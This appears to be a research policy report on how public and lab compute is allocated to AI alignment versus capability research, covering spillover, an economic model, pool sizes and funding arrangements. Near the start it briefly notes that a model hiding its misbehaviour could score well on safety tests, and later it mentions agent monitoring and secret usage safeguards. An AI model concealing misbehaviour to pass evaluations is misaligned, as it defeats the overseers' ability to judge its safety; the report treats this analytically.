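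Automation could also help capability research more than safety research because, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, safety is harder to measure. For example, a model that hides its misbehaviour may get a good safety score without being safe. If automation does favour capability research, a public pool that pays for better research agents could speed up both fields and still leave safety further behind.

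Automation could also bring a net benefit. Chan and colleagues mention AI forecasting, which might help people anticipate attacks and could turn out to be easier to automate than the capabilities it protects against. They found little data on whether safety teams' productivity gains differ from other teams', and they recommend that companies measure this by testing AI systems on both kinds of research and by surveying staff. Trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI would give better evidence but would be more expensive.

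### Spillover in an economic model

In Gan's economic model, spillover can vary. A frontier lab initially gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Without intervention, the lab takes 18 months to develop AI that outperforms the top human experts, and the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI is 75%.

A regulator can increase the share of compute that goes to safety research by taking compute from customers or from capability research. Customers lose either way, because they get less compute now or wait longer for better models. The regulator wants to minimize the risk of catastrophe while keeping this loss within a fixed limit and delaying no stage of progress by more than a year. Knowledge from safety research accumulates and reduces all later risk.

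In the model's simplest version, the regulator must choose fixed shares before learning how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possible "technologies": a baseline, nine that each change one assumption, and three that combine several changes. In some, safety research is less productive, or its results apply less well to stronger models. In others, the danger continues after the 18 months. Three of the 13 include spillover.

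Gan represents spillover by adding a fraction of the safety compute to the capability compute. If x and s are the shares for capability and safety research, the pace of progress depends on

x + 0.2·s

where 0.2 plays the same role as k. When the regulator raises the safety share from 5% to 14.5% at the customers' expense, this sum grows from 0.51 to 0.529, or 3.7%. Doubling research compute in the model does not double the pace, since the pace follows the square root, so capability research speeds up by about 1.8%.

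Gan judges a rule by its regret, which is how much higher the risk is than under the best rule the regulator could have chosen with full knowledge. The table gives some results for the smallest of his three budgets, assuming customers can use all the compute that capability research eventually frees.

| Technology | Risk under the fixed rule | Risk under the informed choice | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
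| Baseline | 58.05% | 58.05% | 0.00 |
| Safety research half as productive | 88.38% | 88.38% | 0.00 |
| Spillover | 58.68% | 53.24% | 5.44 |
| Spillover, with safety progress growing with total compute | 36.18% | 30.28% | 5.90 |
| Spillover, with weak research that transfers poorly | 98.06% | 97.82% | 0.24 |

For the ten technologies without spillover, the fixed rule stays within 0.28 percentage points of the informed choice at every regulator budget in the main calibration. When Gan varies the model's other parameters, the largest gap is 1.13 points. The regret from spillover is 7.2 to 10.7 points across the same variants.

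The regret comes from a missed opportunity to do more safety research, not from spillover making that research dangerous. Under the fixed rule, spillover raises the risk only from 58.05% to 58.68%. It also brings better models to customers sooner, so they lose less from the extra safety research than the regulator had allowed for. A regulator who knew this would choose more safety research, up to the loss it had originally allowed for.

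All the risk figures are assumptions. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says his numbers show what that example implies and are not estimates. He also chose the 0.2 without data, and all three spillover technologies use it. For a funder, the model suggests only that if spillover changes the cost of safety research, knowing whether a project has spillover can be worth more than knowing how productive the project will be. But Gan assumes that this knowledge is free and perfect, and that a regulator controls all of a lab's compute, which no allocation committee does.

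### Reasons to worry less about spillover

One reply is that developers only adopt safety methods they find useful. Learning from human feedback spread because it made products better, and an equally safe method that made chatbots worse might never have been used. On this view, safety research can't have any effect without also advancing capabilities somewhat.

Companies sometimes adopt safety methods that bring them no capability benefit. In 2025 Anthropic described filters that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for attempts to get help with weapons. The filters made the model about 24% more expensive to run and caused it to refuse harmless requests slightly more often. Anthropic still used such filters for Claude Opus 4, because its own safety policy required stronger protection. A committee that rejected every project that could also advance capabilities would still have useful projects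 to fund, but it would have to rely on policies, laws or customers to get companies to adopt the results.

Looking at the capability gain alone may also be a mistake. A project that solves an important safety problem and slightly speeds up capability research could be better than one that achieves nothing in either field. Ren and colleagues similarly want research that improves safety more than ordinary progress would, and they don't object to every method that also makes models more capable.

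The frontier labs may find the same results anyway. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 backflip paper, argued in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that learning from feedback had by then made little difference to what AI companies could sell, because training a model to imitate good answers would have worked almost as well. He added that as the method became more valuable, it became more certain that someone would have developed it. Christiano has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but OpenAI's own comparison gives it some support. A version trained only to imitate good answers did better with users than GPT-3, though not as well as the version trained on feedback.

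If a lab would have found a method by itself six months later, the spillover is only six months of the method's benefit. The safety gain should be discounted too, since the lab might also have achieved that by itself. Companies have more reason to look for results that improve their products, so the discount is probably larger for capabilities. This suggests that k is often lower than a list of who used a paper would imply, but nobody can observe what the labs would otherwise have done.

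### What a committee would have to judge

Suppose a committee accepts these points and ranks proposals by the ratio of safety gain to capability gain. It has three proposals that need equal amounts of compute, and its reviewers have managed to estimate the gains of each in the same units. The numbers are invented.

| Proposal | Safety gain | Capability gain | Ratio | Net gain if w = 1 | Net gain if w = 2 |
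|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test for flattery | 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 3.5 | 3 |
| A new method of learning from feedback | 20 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| A filter for jailbreaks | 8 | 0.4 | 20 | 7.6 | 7.2 |

The filter ranks first by ratio and the new method last. But the new method would bring more safety progress than the other two projects together. The committee needs a weight w to decide whether that is worth the capability gain, where w is the amount of safety progress it would give up to avoid one unit of capability progress. The net gain is the safety gain minus w times the capability gain. The new method is the best choice if w is below 1.25 and the worst if w is above about 1.7.

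The value of w depends on how dangerous reviewers think faster AI progress is, so they can't settle it by reading the proposals more carefully. People who work on AI disagree widely about that danger, and two expert reviewers could agree on every technical detail of the new method and still rank it at opposite ends of the list.

The gains are also hard to estimate because they depend on what the labs would have done without the project. Suppose the new method adds 20 units of safety and 10 of capability, but the labs would soon have achieved half of that safety gain and 80% of that capability gain anyway. The project then adds only 10 units of safety and 2 of capability, and the ratio of safety to capability rises from 2 to 5. A reviewer who knows the technique well may still have no idea what several secretive companies plan to do next year.

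Committees could ask for evidence on the first route, in which the method itself makes models more useful. In a small trial, the flattery team could train one model with its method and another without, then report how often each flatters and how well each does on mathematics and programming tests. Ren and colleagues similarly recommend that designers of new benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with capability. They found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks had a high correlation, so a paragraph in the application explaining why the work is safe would be a weak substitute for a trial.

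A trial wouldn't reveal much about the other two routes. In early 2022, a reviewer of the induction-head study would have had to foresee that a group at another institution would use the finding to design a rival to attention. ChatGPT came five years after the backflip, while a NAIRR award lasts one year. AI systems might eventually help with such forecasts, since Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than experts which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. But the systems were predicting the ideas' own results, and spillover depends on what other people do with those results.

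Applicants will also learn what the committee wants. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants, and that people tend to accept research as safety-relevant if it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. Anonymous review like Webb's would reduce the influence of reputation but not the incentive to mislabel research. If an applicant leaves out a method's commercial uses, reviewers are unlikely to have enough time to find them all.

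## How small the public pool is beside the frontier labs

A committee could judge spillover perfectly and still have little influence if it handed out only a tiny part of the compute in use. The argument's last premise is that the committee's pool is a large part of what the whole field uses. Pool share is one way to check this:

Pool share = compute the committee hands out ÷ compute the field uses

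Whether a public pool of compute is large enough to influence research depends on which research a committee wants to change. To slow capability research, the committee would need a large share of all the compute used for AI research. To move academics from studying flattery to studying interpretability, it would need a large share only of the compute that alignment researchers outside the labs use, so a pool too small to affect capability research could still matter.

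Comparing pools also requires a common unit, because their chips differ. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the growth of AI, uses the H100 equivalent. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines this as 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which is Nvidia's specification for the H100. Chips work more slowly on more precise numbers, so an H100 performs about half as many operations a second at 16 bits. The unit doesn't account for memory or networking, so a thousand old chips that add up to 300 H100 equivalents may be less useful than 300 real H100s.

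### The size of the public pools

For *Computing Commons* (2025), Davies and Vipra interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts about government-funded compute. They distinguish general-purpose supercomputers, machines built for AI, networks of smaller centres, and vouchers for commercial clouds. Machines built for AI are the easiest to compare with a lab's chips. General-purpose supercomputers spend much of their time on climate models and other simulations, and a voucher scheme has a budget instead of a number of chips.

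NAIRR combines supercomputers with commercial clouds and seems to have no official figure for its total capacity. An unofficial figure for the pilot is 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is equivalent to about 1,900 H100s if the operations are on 8-bit numbers, or 3,800 if they are on 16-bit numbers. Both are plausible, since DeltaAI and Vista together have 1,064 chips of this class and the pilot also uses other machines. But many of these machines also serve researchers outside NAIRR, so the pilot gets only part of their capacity.

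| Pool | Capacity | H100 equivalents (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, United States | 3.77 exaFLOPS (unofficial) | 1,900 to 3,800 |
| National systems, Canada, 2025 | 19,475 RGUs | about 1,600 |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 Grace Hopper chips | about 5,400 |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 Grace Hopper chips | about 24,000 |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | 256 A100 GPUs | about 80 |

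The Canadian figure is approximate because the Digital Research Alliance counts chips in reference units weighted partly by memory, and an H100 counts as roughly 12. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is the main machine in Britain's AI Research Resource. JUPITER, which opened in 2025, is far larger than the others, but it serves European science in general.

Only the last pool in the table is reserved for safety research. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has lent it to outside researchers for free. Its A100s are three generations behind Nvidia's newest data-centre chips, and the cluster has about as much computing power as ten servers with eight H100s each.

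### What the frontier labs use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five frontier labs used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
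| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, more than 1,600 times the higher estimate for the NAIRR pilot and about 180 times the American, Canadian, British and German pools combined. Even the low ends of the five ranges add up to 4.3 million.

The OpenAI estimate is the most reliable because OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated which Nvidia chips OpenAI had added each year, calculated how many of them the added power could run, and converted the totals to H100 equivalents. It also used a second method, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud compute bill and typical rental prices, and got 1.64 million H100 equivalents.

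Epoch AI based its estimate for Anthropic mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For DeepMind and Meta, it had to guess how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI and everything else, and it calls its split for Meta "pretty rough".

These figures measure use, which matters more here than ownership because whoever rents a chip decides what to run on it. Ownership is distributed very differently. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from cloud companies.

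Epoch AI also estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. New chips take months to install, so between 12 and 16 million were probably running. The five labs therefore used between 38% and 51% of the compute in operation. Other users included smaller AI developers, image generators, and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Much of the world's compute is used for work unrelated to alignment or even to research, so a pool's share of the total is a poor measure of its influence on alignment research.

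### How Anthropic divides its compute

In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates how Anthropic divided its compute spending. Serving paying customers cost at most $2.38 billion, and free access to Claude at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use. Internal use includes Anthropic's staff using Claude, and not all of that is research.

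The bill also helps check the estimate of how many chips Anthropic has. If Anthropic had run 1.19 million H100 equivalents throughout the first half of 2026, it would have paid about $1.73 an hour for each one. That is well below October's market prices for an H100, but Anthropic signs long contracts and uses many cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. Its capacity also grew during those months, so the true price was probably even lower.

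OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the five labs together also put half of their compute into research and training, that half is about 3.1 million H100 equivalents. The figure is rough because the other three companies have not published a comparable split.

### What share the labs give to safety

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed how much of its research compute goes to safety, but news organisations reported the figures differently. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters), reported that safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12% of the computing power used for research that AI carried out itself. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Bloomberg), reported that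 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", as did Scripps News.

Soni's version is more likely to be right. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* matches it and gives the dates of the sample week, 13 to 20 July. Anthropic's post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also treats the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute as separate measurements, which some reporters may have merged. One percentage therefore covers all of Anthropic's AI research and the other covers the part in which AI did the work, so they are not the ends of a range.

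Both figures are also shares of research compute only. If research, training and internal use take about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, 6% of that portion is about 4% of the total.

The 6% may be too low as a measure of safety work, because Anthropic counted compute that served safety and capability equally as capability work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on people's expertise than on compute. But Anthropic classified its own work, and one week may not be typical, since a single large training run could have changed the percentage a lot. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check figures like these.

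Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more regular system. Each company would log every job's GPU-hours and details such as its type, user, model and data. It would weight the hours by chip power, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think a company under pressure could cheat the basic version, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean six percentage points of a company's compute, the error would still be larger than Anthropic's whole safety share. Such a system might reveal a big cut in capability research but be too imprecise to confirm a small increase in safety research.

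OpenAI estimates that its new continuous monitoring of AI agents takes about 20% extra compute relative to the jobs it monitors, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A job that uses 100 GPU-hours would need another 20 for monitoring, or a sixth of the combined total. This monitoring may prevent accidents, but it is part of running the agents and needn't teach anyone how to align a model, so the 20% is not a measure of how much compute goes to safety research.

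#### One lab's safety compute in chips

Two-thirds of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100 equivalents is about 790,000, and the safety share, 6% of that, is about 47,000. This estimate combines a chip count from December 2025, spending from the first half of 2026, and a percentage from one week in July. Anthropic has added many chips since December, so the real number for July was probably higher.

Six percent of $5.93 billion is about $356 million for half a year, or almost $2 million a day. At that rate, and at October's median advertised price, Anthropic would spend enough on safety compute every two and a half hours to train both of the 7-billion-weight models described earlier. Few university groups could pay for that training without a dedicated grant.

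If Anthropic raised its safety share from 6% to 7%, safety research would gain about 7,900 H100 equivalents, at least twice the capacity of the whole NAIRR pilot. So managers inside the labs probably make the most important decisions about compute for alignment research. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared by all its work, and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

When a lab denies its own researchers compute, the effect can be much the same as when a telescope committee denies astronomers observing time. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had turned down requests for compute from its superalignment team. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by 2023. According to one of Fortune's sources, the team published some research but couldn't pursue its more ambitious ideas. Its members couldn't rent equivalent compute elsewhere,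 because experiments on OpenAI's unreleased models have to run on OpenAI's systems.

### NAIRR's share under different definitions

The table compares the NAIRR pilot, at the 8-bit estimate of 1,900 H100 equivalents, with five definitions of "the field". Where the field is safety or alignment research, only the part of the pilot that supports such research should count. NAIRR doesn't publish that part's share of the compute, so the table assumes a tenth, or 190 H100 equivalents.

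| The field | Compute in the field (H100 equivalents) | Part of NAIRR counted | Pool share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI compute running in the world, December 2025 | 12–16 million | 1,900 | 0.012–0.016% |
| The five labs, all uses, December 2025 | 6.1 million | 1,900 | 0.03% |
| The five labs, research and training (assumed to be half) | 3.1 million | 1,900 | 0.06% |
| Anthropic's safety research, 2026 | 47,000 | 190 | 0.4% |
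| Alignment research outside the labs (assumed) | 430–1,900 | 190 | 10–44% |

Nobody seems to have measured the compute in the last row. The range is the sum of the 190 from NAIRR, the 80 at the Center for AI Safety, and whatever outside researchers rent. If they spend $5 million a year renting H100s at $3.53 an hour, they can run about 160 of them year-round, or about 1,600 if they spend $50 million. The sum leaves out GPUs that universities own and other public pools, so the real share could well be below 10%.

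If the unofficial figure for NAIRR refers to 16-bit numbers, the first four shares double and the last becomes 18 to 61%. The choice of field changes the result far more. The share for outside alignment research is at least 150 times the share for the labs' research compute, and no plausible correction to the count of NAIRR's chips would close that gap.

The fifth premise is therefore false for anyone who wants to influence AI research as a whole. In the earlier calculation, a pool of 100 units moved half of its compute from capability research to safety research, and safety research gained 27 units in the invented compute case. With a pool of 1,900 H100 equivalents, safety research would gain about 510, or 1% of Anthropic's safety compute alone, and capability research would grow by about 20. Even in the telescope-like case, where no refused project finds compute elsewhere, capability research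 would shrink by 950 H100 equivalents, or 0.03% of what the labs use for research and training.

The public pool is so small that the speed of AI progress hardly depends on whether the refused projects buy compute elsewhere. Spillover could still matter, because a new training method can spread to every lab even if finding it took little compute.

Allocating compute may give a committee some influence over which topics academic alignment researchers study. A committee that controls a fifth of the compute in a small field can decide whether some projects happen, especially those that cost more than a normal grant. It would have little effect on the topics chosen by alignment researchers at the frontier labs, who have most of the compute.

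### How the gap has changed

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) collected data on about 500 large machines and found that companies' share of total performance had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The data covered only a fraction of the world's machines, but the shift toward companies is clear.

More recently, the labs appear to have pulled further ahead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The world's total compute roughly tripled in 2025. Canada's GPU capacity also tripled between its 2024 and 2025 competitions, so it kept pace with the world but not with OpenAI. A country can't usually repeat such a jump the next year, because it replaces its large machines only about every five years.

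If the labs' compute quadruples each year and a public pool stays the same size, the pool shrinks relative to the labs' compute by a factor of 16 in two years. The labs have already signed contracts for much of the growth. Anthropic has committed $417 billion to compute and infrastructure since the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure in Hindustan Times. Tom's Hardware puts the total for the deals named in the prospectus at about $800 billion. Some of these contracts run into the 2030s, and several allow one side to cancel.

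Public plans are much smaller. NSF is paying $35 million over five years for NAIRR's operations centre, and none of that money buys chips. The same amount would cover Anthropic's compute bill for about 17 hours. The British government plans to expand its AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. Twenty times Isambard-AI would be about 110,000 H100 equivalents, which is large by academic standards but 6% of what OpenAI was using in December 2025.

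The labs' growth may slow. Epoch AI points out that if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the total, they will reach about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. A public pool could then grow as fast as the labs if governments kept buying, but its share would by then be much smaller than it is now, and it would be competing with the labs for the same chips.

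### Whether labs use what outsiders find

A small pool could still matter if outside researchers make discoveries with little compute and the labs adopt them. A finding that made Anthropic's safety research 1% more productive would be worth about 470 H100 equivalents to the company, more than twice the compute this report assumes NAIRR gives to safety.

Diminishing returns also make a small pool of compute more useful than its size suggests. In Gan's economic model, half of a lab's safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If the same square-root relationship held between separate groups studying different problems, outside researchers with 190 H100 equivalents would produce about 6% as much compute-dependent knowledge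 as Anthropic does with 47,000, despite having only 0.4% as much compute. However, Gan assumed the relationship rather than measured it, and outsiders who duplicated the labs' work would add much less.

But the labs can run cheap projects too. The money Anthropic is estimated to spend on safety compute in half a year could fund nearly 20,000 projects like the $18,000 automated-research demonstration of April 2026. Outsiders therefore need an advantage other than compute, such as an idea the labs have overlooked or a reason for the public to trust their results.

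#### Direct preference optimization

In one case, a lab adopted a method from a university. Training a chatbot on human feedback usually requires a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), from Stanford University, showed how to train the chatbot without the second model, directly on pairs of answers, by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

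"Direct Preference Optimization" tested its training method on models with up to about 6 billion weights, so each training run would have cost no more than a small research grant. A year later Meta used the method to train Llama 3, whose largest version had 405 billion weights. Meta reported that a standard reinforcement-learning method needed more compute for large models and produced a chatbot that was worse at following instructions.

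The case supports the reply. A result from small models also worked on a model nearly 70 times larger, and the lab quickly adopted it and said so. The Stanford group didn't need a frontier lab's chips, although it used preference data that Anthropic had published.

The case also shows the limits of the reply. Meta said it chose the method because it cost less and performed better, so it had a commercial motive. This is the kind of alignment research that also advances capabilities. The case gives no reason to expect that a lab would be as quick to adopt a method that made its chatbot safer but more expensive or less popular.

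#### Epoch AI's automation scale

Anthropic has also adopted an outside tool that does not improve its products. It used Epoch AI's scale to measure how much of its research AI carries out. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research at that level in August 2026.

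An outside scale appeals to a company that wants the public to believe its figures, since people would have more reason to distrust a scale the company designed itself. But Epoch AI did not need a cluster to define six levels, so no compute committee could have influenced whether the scale existed. The scale also measures research and contains no finding about how to align a model.

Two successes can't show how often labs use outside work, because papers that no lab adopted are much harder to find. If labs used one outside finding in ten, the pool's contribution in the square-root example would fall from 6% of Anthropic's to 0.6%, unless the findings they chose were much better than average. A committee could improve its chances of funding work that labs use by asking applicants which lab might use their result and what that lab would have to change. But it would then probably favour topics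 the labs already care about, and fund less of the work that they have no commercial reason to do themselves.

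## Arrangements that would keep some of a telescope committee's power

The people who allocate a public compute pool such as NAIRR can decide whether some academic alignment projects go ahead, but they have little influence over the rest of AI research. A funder could reserve a whole pool for alignment research, a lab could share resources that nobody else sells, or a government could set rules for how labs divide their own compute. Each arrangement would make some of the argument's false premises true, but not all of them.

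| Arrangement | Who decides | What they grant | Premises it restores | Premises still broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved pool | A funder and its reviewers | Money, cloud credits, advice | Influence over a whole subject; a large share of the compute used outside the labs | Sole supply; work that serves only its stated aim; partly, use as approved |
| Privileged access | The lab that owns the model | Uses of a model that ordinary customers can't buy | Sole supply; use as approved, if the lab runs the experiments | Work that serves only its stated aim |
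| Rules on labs' compute | A regulator sets the share, and the lab picks the projects | Part of the lab's own compute | A large share of the field's compute; sole supply, for the lab's staff | Use as approved; work that serves only its stated aim |

### A pool reserved for alignment research

In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research alone. It began with £15 million (about $20 million) and promises of compute from Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later and brought the total to £27 million. AISI announced the first 60 awards in February 2026.

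*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that more than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. AISI judged their short first applications on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each shortlisted team then had four weeks to develop its proposal with a "research sponsor", an expert assigned to help. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the developed proposals, and each funder could also score them by its own criteria. About one applicant in thirteen succeeded, a slightly lower rate than in Webb's Cycle 5.

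The sponsors give AISI influence that doesn't depend on refusing anyone. A team that wants to win will probably take its sponsor's advice about which experiment to run first. This may improve the proposals, but it could also make 101 ideas more alike.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, and averaged about £450,000. The grants can pay for salaries, which matters if alignment research lacks people more than chips. Teams can also get credits for cloud computing and commercial models. The technology news site DIGIT put the cloud credits at up to £5 million in total. At the $5.97 an hour Amazon charged for reserved H100s in October 2026, that would buy about 1.1 million H100-hours, or 130 H100s running for a year. An equal split would give each team 18,600 hours, enough for eight flattery studies or about a third of the experiment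 that trains two models from scratch.

If the teams used all these credits in one year, they would use roughly 6 to 23% as much compute as the earlier estimate gives for all alignment researchers outside the labs. But the whole £27 million fund, including salaries, equals about 18 days of Anthropic's estimated spending on safety compute.

Other funders can add to a reserved pool without setting up their own. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that joined the Alignment Project this way and will each receive up to $165,000 a year.

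#### Whether the fund changes what people study

Reserving the money settles the first premise for alignment as a whole, since nobody can spend it on farming or cancer research. The effect on topics within alignment is less clear.

In *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute asks for work on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, or on how to design systems that don't try. It lists questions for each discipline, from the most theoretical to the most experimental, and welcomes proposals that fit none of them. It also says that the length of an entry doesn't reflect the topic's importance. This broad invitation is closer to Webb's special initiatives than to a ranking of approaches.

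AISI describes three of the 60 projects in some detail, and the fund seems to have made more difference to some than to others. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris apply the theory of incentives and information to AI systems, including to the question of what a system should remember or forget. Few economists study this, so the fund may have helped bring new people into the field. Another supports Scientist AI, a system from the non-profit LawZero in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero exists to build safer AI of this kind and would probably have worked on it without the grant. In the third, the Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli test an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) whose results are easier to predict. Silverstein had already helped develop the method, so the grant seems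 to pay for a larger test and a new application.

The optimiser project also shows that reserving a pool of compute doesn't prevent capability spillover. The team will examine whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, and any AI company would want to know the answer.

Three examples that AISI chose to publicise can't show how the other 57 teams would have spent their time. The 41 shortlisted teams that weren't selected would be more informative. If most of them carried out their projects with other money, the fund mainly pays for work that would have happened anyway.

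It is too early to judge the research itself. There seem to be no published results from the fund as a whole, and most projects have been running for less than a year.

The fund's future is also uncertain. In February AISI promised a second round in the summer, but it now says on its website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. An astronomer who is rejected one year can apply to Webb again the next, but a mathematician considering a move into alignment has less reason to make it for a single competition. A smaller fund that reliably opened every year might therefore lead more researchers to switch fields.

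#### How well the fund holds its teams to their plans

AISI normally pays each month in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. A team that abandoned its approved project would risk the next payment, which is a stronger check than NAIRR's short reports. This check works less well for cloud credits, because a team can't return credits it has already used for something else. Paying in arrears also favours universities that can cover several months of salaries over small organisations that can't, and AISI allows advance payment only in exceptional cases.

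Labs have more influence over this fund than over NAIRR's research agenda. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also fund it, and the advisory board includes a Google DeepMind researcher and a member of OpenAI's board. The labs could use their scores to favour projects that suit their products or avoid ones that might embarrass them.

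Nothing published suggests that they have done so. The board also includes several academics and the head of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI. An OpenAI vice president said the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions. If labs pay for such teams and let others choose them, the public gets research it would otherwise have had to fund. AISI could make the arrangement easier to trust by publishing the funders' scores alongside the panel's.

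### Access that money can't buy

One H100 does the same work as another, so a team that loses its allocation can rent a replacement. But a researcher who wants to study a particular frontier model needs access to that model. Only Anthropic can let a researcher read Claude's internal calculations, however large the researcher's grant.

The flattery team, for example, could buy enough access to Claude to test whether it flatters. But to find out whether Claude represents the right answer internally when it gives a wrong one, the team would need access to Claude's internals. Anthropic could stop that study by refusing access, much as a telescope committee can stop a study that needs Webb by refusing time.

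Controlling access to a model gives a lab less of a telescope committee's power when researchers use the model as a tool. If one lab refuses to let a team use its best model to write code, the team can try a competitor's. The refusal matters only as long as the competitors' models are clearly worse.

#### Anthropic's limits on Fable

Anthropic imposed a restriction of this kind in June 2026. Its new model Fable came with safeguards to prevent customers from using it for frontier AI development, while Anthropic's own researchers used Fable and the more powerful, unreleased Mythos for that purpose, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Anthropic initially kept the safeguards secret to make them harder to get around. After widespread anger, it disclosed them but kept them in place.

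This restriction, unlike a refusal to supply chips, applies to a type of work, however much the customer is willing to pay. Someone who wants to slow capability research would want a restriction like this. But Anthropic exempted itself, so the work could continue there.

Anthropic said it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode America's advantage. Transformer also mentions a theory that a larger lead would make it easier for the company to pause later and put more compute into alignment. Or Anthropic may just not want to help its competitors. All three motives would lead to the same restriction, and outsiders can't tell which mattered most. Transformer argues that the more important question is who should make such decisions, and concedes that forcing a company to sell to its competitors would have its own problems.

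Restrictions on capability research could also affect alignment research. A team that uses AI agents to run training experiments, as in Anthropic's demonstration in April, does many of the same things as a team building a more capable model. The team can ask for an exception if a filter blocks its requests openly, but if the filter is secret, it may blame its own idea when an experiment fails.

#### Who else could decide

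Some outsiders already get better access to AI models than ordinary customers do. AISI tells job applicants that its staff have priority access to top models. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model. METR and SecureBio, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, gained privileged access in October 2026.

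Outsiders mostly get such access to evaluate a model, checking what it can do or whether its safeguards work. They may learn a lot about alignment while doing this, but a university group with an unusual theory about flattery in models usually can't apply for the same access.

Researchers can get full access to open models without asking a lab. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that Northeastern University leads with NSF funding, hosts large open models and lets researchers read and change their internal calculations over the internet. Its managers, who don't work for a lab, could choose among proposals much as a telescope committee does. But a team they turned down could still run the same models on rented machines. The weights of Llama 3's largest version take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so they need two machines with eight H100s each, which would rent for about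 $56 an hour in total at October's median advertised price. The team would only have to pay for the machines and do a lot of engineering that the service would have saved it.

The independently managed open services have no monopoly, and the labs that do have one make their own decisions. A lab could get closer to Webb's arrangement by setting aside a fixed amount of access each year and letting an outside committee choose the projects. The lab's staff would run the approved experiments and return the results, as the observatory's staff do. A team would get a measurement of Claude's internal calculations, for instance, without holding a copy of Claude.

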